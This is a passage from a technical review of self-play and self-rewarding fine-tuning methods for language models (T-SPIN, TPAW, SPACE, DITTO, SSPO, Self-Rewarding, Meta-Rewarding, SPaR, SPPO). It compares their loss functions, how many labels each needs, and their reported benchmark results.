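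### Adding a third answer

T-SPIN adds an answer that the initial model wrote before any self-play, y₀. For the thank-you card, this answer was a list of ten questions such as "What is the name of the organization?". The reference should beat the model's latest answer, and the latest answer should beat the initial one. With the constants that Wang and colleagues used, and ℓ for the logistic loss, the T-SPIN loss is

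ℓ(log p_new(y | x) − log p_new(y′ | x)) + 0.1 × ℓ(log p_new(y′ | x) − log p_new(y₀ | x))

Iteration 0 omits the second term because y′ and y₀ then come from the same model. The term is meant to keep the loss useful if the latest answers become as good as the references, since the latest answers will still differ from the initial ones.

The formula also contains no older model. The opponent's objective includes a bonus for entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers, in place of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. The same steps as before then give a reward equal to the log-probability of the answer. Training needs no second set of weights in memory, and the initial answers have to be generated only once.

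Removing the older model has a theoretical drawback. Suppose the Bonn model has reached the author's 80%. SPIN's logistic loss would leave it there, but the first term of T-SPIN's loss is lowest at 50%. When the author says "yes" and the model says "no", that term rises because the model gives "no" the higher probability, and the opposite pairs don't lower it enough to compensate. Adding the third answer, from an initial model that split evenly between "no" and "yes", moves the minimum only to 54%. These figures assume exact minimisation, which real training doesn't approach, but they show that T-SPIN isn't guaranteed to settle on the references. Wang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for SPACE but not for T-SPIN.

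T-SPIN's measured results are better than this suggests. Zephyr's average score over ten tests rose in every iteration, from 38.56 to 43.47. IFEval, up 28.3 points, and GSM8K, up 14.8, account for about 88% of the gain. Zephyr's starting scores on these two tests were suspiciously low, so much of the improvement may be in how the model presents its answers. On the other eight tests, T-SPIN gained 0.7 points on average, while SPIN had lost 1.1 by the same iteration. T-SPIN's gain there is small, but it avoided SPIN's losses on knowledge tests.

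Two experiments test parts of T-SPIN separately. In the first, Wang and colleagues removed the third answer (last row of the table). The full method scored 3.1 points higher at iteration 1 and 1.7 higher at iteration 4, so the third answer seems to help. But the results don't fit their reason for including it. Without the third answer, the loss depends entirely on the gap between the reference and the latest answer, so a vanishing gap should do the most damage in the last iterations. Instead, the average dipped in iteration 1, when the gap should still have been wide, and rose slightly in iterations 3 and 4.

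The other experiment kept all three answers but put the previous model back into the reward. The average was lower than T-SPIN's at every iteration, though this result appears only in a chart. This supports the claim that removing the previous model helps. But the self-play version of SimPO also has no previous model in its reward and still declined, so the benefit probably depends on the rest of T-SPIN.

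T-SPIN also weakens the case that falling reference probabilities limit SPIN's gains. Its loss, like SPIN's, depends only on differences, so the reference answers could become less probable without any penalty. They stayed more probable than the model's own answers throughout training, but both could have fallen. Yet T-SPIN and SPACE score about 51.0 and 50.8 with Mistral-7B on the eight tests that the two papers share. With Zephyr, T-SPIN leads by 1.8 points, almost entirely because of IFEval. If controlling each probability separately were essential, SPACE, which does this, should have a clear advantage.

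### A team of past models

Team-based self-play with dual adaptive weighting (TPAW), the method from *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, uses past models for both tasks in the game. The last three models supply the rejected answers. The main player also gets three scores for each answer, one relative to each of those models:

P_j(y) = λ × log(p_new(y | x) / p_j(y | x))

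Here p_j is one of the three past models. The loss for each is ℓ(w × P_j(y) − P_j(y′)), where w is normally 1 but takes a larger constant value when P_j(y) is zero or negative, meaning that the reference answer is no more probable than it was under that past model.

This weight directly penalizes a fall in the probability of the references. With log-ratios of −5 and −15 again, λ = 0.1 and the larger constant set to 2, the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.5 and the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.474. For +1 and −9, the loss stays at 0.313. The weight discourages the fall but doesn't rule it out, because the margin in the first case returns to 1 if the log-ratio of the model's own answer drops to −20.

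A second set of weights divides the training signal among the three past models, giving the most weight to those with the smallest margins. If the margins are 0, 1 and 2 and the sensitivity constant is 1, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This is meant to keep training from pushing further on comparisons that the main player learned in earlier rounds.

The first round has only one past model, so TPAW has no team and differs from SPIN only in the extra weight on reference answers. Comparing the two methods after this round therefore tests the effect of that weight alone. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, TPAW averaged 57.27 over the six original tests, compared with 57.13 for SPIN. The 0.14-point difference is too small to show that the weight helps, although it might matter more in later rounds, when the model's answers are closer to the references.

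The paper reports that TPAW outperforms its baselines across several models. From the second round onward, however, TPAW differs from SPIN in the range of its opponents, the number of past models in its rewards and both sets of weights. Any of these changes could explain a lead in those rounds, including mixing in old answers, which had already helped Alami and colleagues with a much simpler loss.

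## How few labelled examples are enough?

The published experiments don't show how small a dataset SPIN can work with. Chen and colleagues tested it on as few as 14,000 reference answers, but their starting model had already trained on about 200,000. Two later versions, SPACE and T-SPIN, provide better evidence that self-play saves labels. Starting from a model that had not been through SFT, both ended up slightly ahead with 50,000 reference answers of where SFT did with 200,000. Much smaller sets can be enough for narrower tasks. Seven samples of a person's writing can teach a model some of that person's style if the model already follows instructions.

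### What each method still needs

Two other methods use even fewer demonstrations or preference labels. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, which learns from fewer than ten examples of what a user wants. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposed SSPO, which combines a small set of preference labels with a large set of ordinary prompts and answers.

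| Method | Reference answers | Preference labels | Model it started from in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | one per prompt | none | pretrained, or already through SFT |
| DPO | none | one per pair of answers | through SFT on 200,000 answers |
| SPIN | one per prompt | none | through SFT on 200,000 answers |
| SPACE and T-SPIN | one per prompt | none | the same model, and pretrained Mistral-7B |
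| DITTO | fewer than ten in total | none | instruction-tuned Mistral-7B |
| SSPO | a large set | a small set | instruction-tuned Mistral-7B |

The last column matters because a method's label count usually leaves out whatever the starting model learned from earlier.

None of these methods can train a model on a prompt without an answer, so strictly speaking SPIN isn't semi-supervised. It gets more out of the labelled examples. A developer with 5,000 answered prompts and a million unanswered ones could train only on the 5,000.

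SPIN couldn't learn from the other prompts just by pushing the model away from its own answers. SPACE shows why, because it scores the reference answer and the model's own answer separately. A developer could calculate the term for the model's own answer, log(1 + p_new/p_old), without a reference answer. Suppose the opponent answers the Bonn question "no" half the time and "yes" half the time. If the model doesn't change, the average of this term is 0.693. The average falls to 0.646 if the model moves to 80% "no" or to 80% "yes", so without a reference answer, the loss rewards change in any direction.

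### Training on part of the dataset

Chen and colleagues ran iteration 0 of SPIN on 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 examples, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. After one epoch, larger sets gave higher average leaderboard scores.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more examples from that of more training. With 64 pairs in a batch, one epoch takes about 220 updates on the smallest set, of 14,000 examples, and 780 on the largest, of 50,000. More updates help even without new examples, since a second epoch on the same 50,000 pairs also raised the scores. Training for three or four epochs on the smallest set would have given a fairer idea of how much the extra examples helped.

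A bigger problem is that all the examples came from Ultrachat200k, which the starting model had already been trained on. The result therefore shows how many of those examples SPIN has to reuse to improve this model, but not that 14,000 labelled examples, or even 50,000, would be enough to train a model from the pretrained stage.

The same problem affects the best-known claim about T-SPIN, that it matches SFT with a quarter of the data. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang and colleagues trained Zephyr, the same starting model, on subsets of Ultrachat200k. T-SPIN averaged 42.56 after two iterations on 50,000 examples. SFT averaged 40.65 after two epochs on the same number of examples and 42.01 on all 200,000. But Zephyr had already been trained on all 200,000 before these runs, so T-SPIN's result also depended on the full dataset.

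T-SPIN's half-point lead over SFT on the full dataset comes from one test, IFEval, where it scored 7.7 points higher. Two SPIN runs by the same group had differed by 11 points on that test. On the other nine tests, T-SPIN was 0.2 points behind on average.

These runs also used different amounts of computing. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of epochs per T-SPIN iteration, but if it was two, as in SPACE, T-SPIN trained on about 500,000 answers over two iterations, counting both references and generated answers. SFT trained on 100,000 answers in the smaller run and 400,000 in the larger one. On that assumption, T-SPIN got about five times as much training as SFT when both used the same data, but the amounts were closer when SFT used the full dataset. T-SPIN also needed computing to generate its answers before training on them.

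### The cleaner test on Mistral-7B

Mistral-7B is a better model for this question because it had only been pretrained. In the SPACE paper, Wang and colleagues trained it for two iterations on 12,000, 25,000 and 50,000 examples from Ultrachat200k and compared the results with SFT on 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000. They report that SPACE with 50,000 examples "significantly outperforms" SFT with 200,000.

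The SFT averages appear only in a chart, but *Triplets Better Than Pairs* gives full scores for SFT on the same model and dataset. The two papers share eight tests, and Mistral-7B's starting scores are identical on all of them, so their results can be roughly compared. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Reference answers | Average on the eight shared tests |
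|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.6 |
| SFT | 200,000 | 49.6 |
| SPIN, best iteration in either paper | 50,000 | 48.0 |
| T-SPIN, iteration 1 | 50,000 | 48.9 |
| SPACE, iteration 1 | 50,000 | 50.1 |
| T-SPIN, iteration 4 | 50,000 | 51.0 |
| SPACE, iteration 4 | 50,000 | 50.8 |

SPACE was half a point ahead of SFT after two iterations and 1.3 points ahead after five. On the ten tests in its paper, T-SPIN didn't overtake SFT until iteration 3. Most of its gain in that iteration came from a 10-point jump on IFEval, but it would still have been 0.4 points ahead of SFT without that test. SPIN never caught up with SFT, so any saving in labels on this model comes from the changes that SPACE and T-SPIN made to the loss.

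These results suggest that, with a quarter of the reference answers, SPACE and T-SPIN can do as well as SFT and probably a little better. In this comparison, SPACE's lead after two iterations is about the size of the variation between runs, so "significantly" is too strong.

The results also don't show that SFT needed 200,000 answers. The SFT scores in the SPACE paper flatten between 100,000 and 400,000 examples, and neither paper's comparison on Mistral-7B includes SFT on the same 50,000 examples used for self-play. If SFT on those 50,000 examples also came close to 49.6, the other 150,000 answers would have been of little use to either method. On Zephyr, going from 50,000 to 200,000 examples raised the SFT average by 1.4 points, but Zephyr had already been trained on all of them.

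The largest SFT set contains the same 200,000 examples twice, so it can't show whether more annotated answers would help. Wang and colleagues take the flattening as a sign that they would bring limited benefit, but the step from 200,000 to 400,000 shows only that a second copy of the same answers brings limited benefit. The duplicated set is more useful for comparing the amount of training. Two iterations of SPACE, with two epochs each on 50,000 pairs, cover 400,000 answers, half of them generated by the model, and one pass over the duplicated set covers the same number. More training alone is therefore unlikely to explain SPACE's advantage.

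The value of this saving depends on who writes the answers. Two iterations of SPACE took about eight hours on eight H100 processors. If people wrote the other 150,000 answers and spent five minutes on each, they would need 12,500 hours. But OpenAI's models wrote the answers in Ultrachat200k, and generating more such answers may be easier than running several rounds of self-play. The case for self-play is strongest where only an expert can write the reference answers, and none of these experiments used such data.

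### Learning from seven examples

DITTO is the closest relative of SPIN that works with almost no data. Its purpose is narrower. Shaikh and colleagues wanted a model to write as a particular person would, for example in emails, where the usual output of a chatbot sounds generic. A user supplies a few demonstrations, which are reference answers in the terms used here, and DITTO proceeds as follows:

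1. Run SFT briefly on the demonstrations.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Rank the demonstrations above all of the model's answers, and its recent answers above its older ones.
4. Train with the DPO loss on pairs drawn from this ranking, then return to the second step.

The ranking turns a few demonstrations into many comparisons. Suppose there are seven demonstrations, and the model samples ten answers for each in each of four rounds. Pairing responses to the same prompt then gives 280 pairs of a demonstration and a model answer, and 4,200 pairs of model answers from different rounds. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current answer, 20% compare a demonstration with an older answer, and 10% compare two of the model's answers.

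The last group relies on the assumption that the model improves from round to round. T-SPIN later added a similar comparison between its latest and initial answers. Unlike SPIN, DITTO keeps the model from the first step in the denominator of the log-ratio throughout.

Shaikh and colleagues tested the method on 20 authors, with seven training texts for each author. Ten authors came from a collection of emails and blog posts, and ten from a collection of news articles. GPT-4 read a text the author had written and chose which of two generated texts was more like it. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that each method won against the others.

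| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no examples | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, examples in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |

SPIN did worse than plain SFT on the same seven texts. The gap is convincing for news articles, but less so for emails and blogs, where SFT's win rate ranged from 18% for one author to 86% for another. DITTO beat SPIN by 20 points on average. (One passage in the paper puts the difference at 9.3 points, which doesn't match the scores.)

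Further runs on the emails and blogs suggest why SPIN struggled. DITTO's win rate in these comparisons fell from 70.1% to 45.8% when Shaikh and colleagues replaced the fixed model in the denominator with the latest one at each round, as SPIN does. They suspect overfitting, which makes sense with so few examples. Each replacement resets the margins to zero, so the model starts learning to prefer the same seven texts again. With a fixed denominator, the margins stay wide and the training updates get smaller.

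Alami and colleagues found the opposite with larger datasets, where a model tied too closely to its starting point barely improved. The best denominator probably depends on how much data there is to overfit.

The same runs help answer a question that Chen and colleagues' experiments left open, namely whether new answers are useful in themselves or only because each iteration also updates the denominator. With the denominator fixed, DITTO's win rate was 57.3% when it generated all its answers at the start, 12.8 points lower than with regular sampling, so new answers helped even without an updated denominator. Removing the comparisons between demonstrations and older answers lowered the win rate by 6.5 points, and removing those between two of the model's own answers lowered it by 2.

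More samples can partly make up for having few references. When Shaikh and colleagues raised the number of samples per demonstration from two to ten, DITTO's win rate rose by 21% relative to its starting value. Wang and colleagues saw a much smaller benefit with SPACE on 50,000 references. Generating three answers per reference instead of one added about a point after iteration 0, mostly on IFEval, and nothing by iteration 2.

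Additional demonstrations also brought diminishing returns. Compared with a single demonstration, two improved the win rate by about 5%, three by 12% and seven by 15%. Running more than six iterations eventually made the results worse.

GPT-4 may have favoured text that sounded like its own, so Shaikh and colleagues also asked 16 people to judge. Each participant wrote or edited four emails as training examples, then compared outputs for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5% and GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt 51.6%. Prompts the participants wrote won 46.9%. The study didn't include SPIN, and many of the participants were doctoral students who already knew how to prompt language models.

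DITTO started from a model that other people had already tuned to follow instructions, using far more data, so its results don't show that seven examples are enough for instruction tuning. When Shaikh and colleagues instead trained the pretrained version of Mistral on the demonstrations with SFT, it won only 10.4% of its comparisons with DITTO. They conclude that a handful of demonstrations is not enough to teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

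### Using prompts and texts without labels

Several methods use unlabelled material, but they first have to turn it into something that looks like labelled data. Self-Instruct, from 2022, begins with 175 tasks written by people. A language model is given a few of them as examples, writes new tasks like them and answers those. A filter removes tasks that are too similar to existing ones, and the model trains on the rest with SFT. In the original experiment, GPT-3 produced about 52,000 instructions this way.

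Instruction backtranslation (2023) works backwards from answers to instructions. It treats passages of web text as answers and trains a model to write the instruction for each one. The model then rates the pairs and keeps the best. The method started with 3,200 human-written examples. Cycle-Instruct (2025) uses no such examples. It trains one model to write questions and another to write answers, and each learns to reconstruct text from the other's output.

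SemiEvol (2024) is closer to ordinary semi-supervised learning. It uses a small labelled set to help the model answer unlabelled questions, then keeps the answers that look most reliable, based on the model's confidence and how well several attempts agree.

Like self-training, all four methods treat generated material as correct once it has passed whatever selection they apply. In principle, a developer could combine them with SPIN by using the selected answers as references. By the first convergence theorem, the model would learn nothing from references that were random samples from its current version, so anything it learned would have to come from the selection.

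In the Bonn example, suppose the model answers "no" half the time, and a filter keeps its "no" answers three times as often as its "yes" answers. The new references are then 75% "no", and SPIN moves the model toward the right answer. A filter that favoured "yes" just as strongly would move it equally far toward the wrong answer. Instruction backtranslation has an advantage because its answers are web text from outside the model. Its mistakes are more likely to be poor matches between question and answer than repetitions of the model's own errors.

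### A few preference labels and many ordinary answers

SSPO is semi-supervised in a different sense. Its "unlabelled" examples have answers, typically from an existing SFT dataset, but no preference labels. Lee and colleagues put the cost of a preference label from an expert at $10 to $30, for five to ten minutes' work. At that price, expert labels for the 62,000 GPT-4-rated pairs that Chen and colleagues used for DPO would have cost between $620,000 and $1.9 million.

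SSPO first trains on the labelled pairs. An answer's reward is its average log-probability per token, times a constant. Preferred answers should then tend to have higher rewards than rejected ones. SSPO estimates the distribution of rewards in each group and finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest answers. It labels unpaired answers with rewards above the threshold as preferred and those below it as rejected, and trains on these provisional labels too.

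If preferred answers had an average reward of 1 and rejected ones an average of −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for equally common groups would be 0, and it would put 16% of the answers in the wrong group. Before training, the developer also has to set an estimate of how many of the unpaired answers are good.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some reward threshold separates every preferred answer in the labelled set from every rejected one with high probability. With 600 labelled pairs and the same spread of rewards in both groups, a 95% guarantee requires the groups' average rewards to be about nine standard deviations apart. Real rewards are unlikely to be that far apart, and Lee and colleagues present the theorem as a conceptual foundation. The practical method doesn't need perfect separation, but its labels will contain errors.

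In their main result, SSPO given 1% of UltraFeedback, the source of Chen and colleagues' preference pairs, beat strong baselines given 10%. Both figures count only preference labels. SSPO also learns from the answers in the SFT data, which DPO can't use, so some of its advantage may come from the answers themselves rather than from sorting them into good and bad. Running SFT on the same answers before DPO would help separate the two effects.

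SPIN always prefers the reference answer, even when it is poor. SSPO can instead place a poor answer from the SFT dataset below the threshold and train against it. This is only as reliable as the reward, though, and the share of training that depends on the reward grows over time. At first, all the weight is on the labelled pairs. Their weight then falls until it equals their share of the data, so with 600 labelled pairs and 59,400 unpaired answers, 99% of the weight would end up on the provisional labels. Lee and colleagues warn that a model which labels its own training data may reinforce its biases. SSPO doesn't fully avoid that risk, because its reward is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, so an answer can score well simply by resembling what the model already tends to write.

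## What happens when the model judges its own answers?

A model that ranks its own answers can train on prompts that have no reference answer. How good it can become depends on how well it judges, rather than on a fixed set of references. In published experiments, this kind of training has greatly raised win rates on open-ended requests but has done little to improve performance on mathematics.

When the model judges its own answers, training has no fixed target. Suppose the model answers "no" to the Bonn question half the time and, as a judge, prefers "no" to "yes" in 80% of comparisons. One exact DPO step with β = 1 raises its share of "no" answers to 80%. Because the judge's preference stays at 80%, the next two steps raise the share to 94% and 98%. SPIN with λ = 1 would also reach 80% if the author answered "no" 80% of the time, but it would stop there. If the judge instead preferred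 "yes", the wrong answer, in 80% of comparisons, the same three steps would take the model to 98% "yes".

### One model writes and grades

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which appeared in the same month as SPIN. They started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model, and two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written and ranked by people. One set had 3,200 prompts with highly ranked answers, and the other had 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer.

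The people who ranked the answers hadn't given scores or reasons, so a model had to supply them. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the 3,200 answers, had it grade the ranked answers, and kept the gradings whose scores agreed with the human order. They then trained the pretrained model on both sets with SFT and ran this loop:

1. Collect new prompts, which another model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes from examples.
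2. Sample four answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the same model grade every answer three times on a five-point scale, and average the scores.
4. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the prompt if their scores are equal.
5. Train the model on the pairs with DPO, then repeat with the new model.

The grading instructions award a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before any training on grading, the model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as humans 65.1% of the time with these instructions, but only 26.6% of the time with another five-point scale that described each score as a separate category.

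The first of the paper's three iterations is the initial SFT, so only the second and third use self-judged training, on 3,964 and 6,942 pairs respectively. The table shows the results. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 everyday requests, and its win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers the model's answer to its own.

| Measure | After SFT | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
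| Average answer length there (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, all categories (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Agreement with human order of two answers (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and human and machine judges tend to favour long answers. Three of the authors compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred the later models. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test was small and the judges had a stake in the result.

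The model became a slightly better judge even though the later rounds included no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is itself a form of instruction following, so the two skills improve together. The gain was only 3 points, compared with the 13.6 that human-ranked examples had added before the loop began. Without those examples, the model gave nearly every answer a 4. Few pairs of answers had different scores, so the two rounds had only 541 and 429 pairs to train on, and the resulting models were much weaker.

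As with SPIN, the model seems to need rejected answers as well as good ones to improve. When Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the SFT data instead of training on pairs, the new model won 29% of its comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%.

The loop relied on more outside help than its 4,830 seed examples. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, had learned from over a million human annotations. The model in training chose every pair of answers, but Claude 2, a stronger model from another company, helped decide when to stop training in each round, and so which version to keep. It did this by comparing answers from successive versions of the model.

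### Does it help to train the judge?

If the answers improve while the judge stays about the same, the judge will eventually be unable to tell them apart. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore has the same model write answers, grade them, and compare its own gradings to pick the better one. DPO then trains the model on pairs of gradings as well as pairs of answers.

The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and added further SFT on the grading examples from Yuan and colleagues. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded each answer eleven times. For each prompt, it then compared its gradings of the answer whose scores varied most, because its grading was least certain there. To keep answers from getting longer, the method chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred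 one and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one.

The table compares this with self-rewarding training that had the same length control but no training on gradings. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard is a similar test with 500 harder requests.

| Test and method | After SFT | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
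|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Self-Rewarding | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |
| Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding | 24.2 | 25.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |

Answers stayed at around 2,000 characters throughout, so length can't explain the 14-point rise on AlpacaEval. This is better evidence than the original experiment provided that self-judged comparisons can improve answers to open-ended requests, at least as judged by GPT-4.

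The case for training the judge is weaker. After three rounds, Meta-Rewarding was 0.6 points ahead on AlpacaEval and 0.6 behind on Arena-Hard. Nearly all of its final lead appeared in round 4, but training on gradings had stopped after round 2, partly because the model's comparisons of gradings had become biased. Its final lead of 1.8 points on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error.

Direct tests of the judge also give a modest result. On 170 pairs of answers, the final Meta-Rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time and the final Self-Rewarding model 53.0%, a difference of about eight pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A judge this poor can still produce useful training data because the method pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of seven answers rather than two random ones. GPT-4 agreed with the model's choice on those pairs about 64% of the time for both methods.

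### Correcting one fault at a time

A correct ranking of two answers doesn't show the model what made one better. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a story that ends with the sentence "The devil is in the details". Of two separately sampled answers, one might retell *Little Red Riding Hood* with the right ending and the other *Hansel and Gretel* without it. The stories would differ in nearly every sentence, though only the difference in their endings is relevant.

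This matters because, in the DPO loss, each token before the first difference between two answers adds the same amount to both log-probabilities and so cancels out. If two 300-token stories differ only in their last ten tokens, the first 290 have no effect on the margin, and the loss can fall only if the right ending gains probability relative to the wrong one. With two different stories, almost every token affects the margin, so the loss can also fall if the model learns to prefer stories about wolves to stories about gingerbread houses. Such accidental preferences should average out over enough pairs, but each round of SPaR trains on only about 5,000 pairs.

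SPaR creates closely matched pairs by having the model correct its own failures. Two copies of the model take part, an actor that writes answers and a refiner that checks and revises them:

1. The actor writes several answers to a prompt with multiple requirements.
2. The refiner checks each answer against the requirements five times, explains what is missing, and takes a majority vote on whether the answer passes.
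3. For an answer that fails, the refiner writes several revisions and checks each of them. If none passes, it revises those revisions, and so on until one does or the search reaches its limit.
4. DPO trains the actor to prefer the successful revision to the failed answer it came from.
5. SFT trains the refiner on its successful revisions and on the verdicts that won the vote.

The third step is a tree search, because each revision can branch into several others. With LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the search had to expand an average of 4.3 revisions in the first round and 3.4 in the third, as the model's answers became easier to repair.

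Cheng and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. In one task, the model had to write a given number of letters, in capitals or lower case. The rejected answers had the wrong number of letters, all in lower case. The preferred answers had the right number, either in lower case or in capitals. When they were in capitals, the model quickly learned to write capitals but improved less at counting than when they were in lower case. In the other task, the model had to write a story with a given first and last sentence. When the preferred answer told a different story from the rejected one, the model did worse after training than before.

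The main results are on IFEval, which a program grades, so a lenient refiner can't inflate the scores. The table gives the average of IFEval's four accuracy scores.

| Model | Original | After SFT | Round 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 74.2 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
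| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 83.4 | none | 84.9 | 85.8 | 86.1 |

All four models improved in every round. On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, SPaR scored about 2 points higher than Self-Rewarding (79.3) and Meta-Rewarding (79.9). GPT-4-Turbo scored 81.3. The three smaller models were first trained on data from GPT-4o-Mini (the SFT column), which wrote the initial 8,000 answers for the actor and about 12,000 checks and revisions for the refiner. On Mistral, this data accounts for almost half of the total gain. The 70-billion-parameter model improved without that SFT, which is the clearest sign that the loop itself works.

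Cheng and colleagues also repeated the LLaMA3-8B run with parts of the method removed. The strictest IFEval measure counts a prompt only if the answer meets all of its requirements exactly. On that measure, self-play had raised the score from 73.4 to 78.0. Leaving out the revised pairs lowered it by 2.6 points, more than half of the gain. Leaving out the tree search lowered it by 2.0 points, and leaving out the repeated rounds by 0.9. These are differences of 5 to 14 prompts out of 541, but the same changes also lowered scores on FollowBench, a second test of following instructions, by 3.1, 1.7 and 2.0 points respectively.

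The real pairs were less tidy than the artificial ones. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the failed answers and their revisions had an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for separately sampled answers. Training on similar pairs also risks likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues found with DPO. SPaR avoids this problem, perhaps partly because it adds a small SFT term that keeps the preferred answer probable. No published run of SPaR omits that term.

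### Self-play with an outside judge

Some methods called self-play use a separate model as the judge. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), the model competes against its own earlier answers, but a small ranking model called PairRM decides which answers win. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), including three of SPIN's authors, developed the method in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*.

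SPPO trains a model to achieve a high win rate instead of a high score. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and scores can't represent circular preferences like these. The goal is a model whose answers win at least half the time against any other model's. In the circular case, that model gives A, B and C a third of the time each.

In each round, the current model writes five answers to every prompt, and PairRM estimates the probability that each would beat each of the others. The average of these probabilities is the answer's win rate. SPPO keeps the best and worst of the five and trains on a squared error for each:

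loss = (log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)) − η × (win rate − 1/2))²

An answer's probability should rise if it wins more than half the time, fall if it wins less, and otherwise stay the same. As in SPIF, each answer has its own target, which here is the change in its log-probability. Wu and colleagues set the constant η to 1,000, so an answer with a win rate of 0.8 has a target of 300. Here too, real training must stop far short of the target. Their guarantee that the method approaches the best possible win rate assumes exact steps and applies to the average of the models from all rounds, not to the last model.

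SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.1% to 28.5% in three rounds, with a gain in each. DPO with the same prompts and judge reached 24.2% in its second round and then fell to 22.3%. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's targets don't depend on how similar two answers are in meaning, and adjusts the targets for that similarity.

Wu and colleagues emphasise that SPPO needs no answers or preferences from GPT-4 or any other stronger model. Its judge, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters, but it brings in outside knowledge because it was trained on large sets of human preferences. According to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, PairRM's training data also included judgments from GPT-4. SPPO therefore shows that a small outside judge can be enough, but not that a model can improve by relying on its own judgment.

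An outside judge isn't always better than the model itself. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO, which uses an outside judge, reached a win rate of 38.8% after three rounds. Meta-Rewarding, in which the model judges its own answers, reached 35.5% after three rounds and 39.4% after four. In another run, replacing Meta-Rewarding's own judge with a 34-billion-parameter reward model lowered the win rate after the first round from 27.9% to 24.6%, perhaps because the reward model favoured long answers.

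### When good and bad answers become alike

Self-judged training can stall, as SPIN does. The preferred and rejected answers both come from the current model, so both improve, and the worst of several samples may end up nearly as good as the best. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind SPACE) measured this on Llama3.1-8B. Over four rounds of self-rewarding training, the difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two became more alike.

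They prove that the DPO gradient for a pair is at most a constant times the distance between the representations of its two answers, so the gradient goes to zero as the distance does. They call this a collapse of training, but as with SPIN, a vanishing gradient can explain only why training stalls.

One variant of self-rewarding takes the preferred and rejected answers from different stages of training. The rejected answer usually comes from the initial model, whose worst answer is used if it scores below the current model's worst. Training with DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes new answers, and the best of these replaces the preferred answer if it scores higher. The current model is then trained on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is discarded. Because each round involves training twice, the method was run for two rounds and compared with four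 rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for self-rewarding. With Qwen2.5-7B, the Arena-Hard score was 34.4, compared with 21.5. These large gains agree with the results of Alami and colleagues and of T-SPIN, which also benefited from older rejected answers. The advantage on TruthfulQA was smaller, at 2.7 points.

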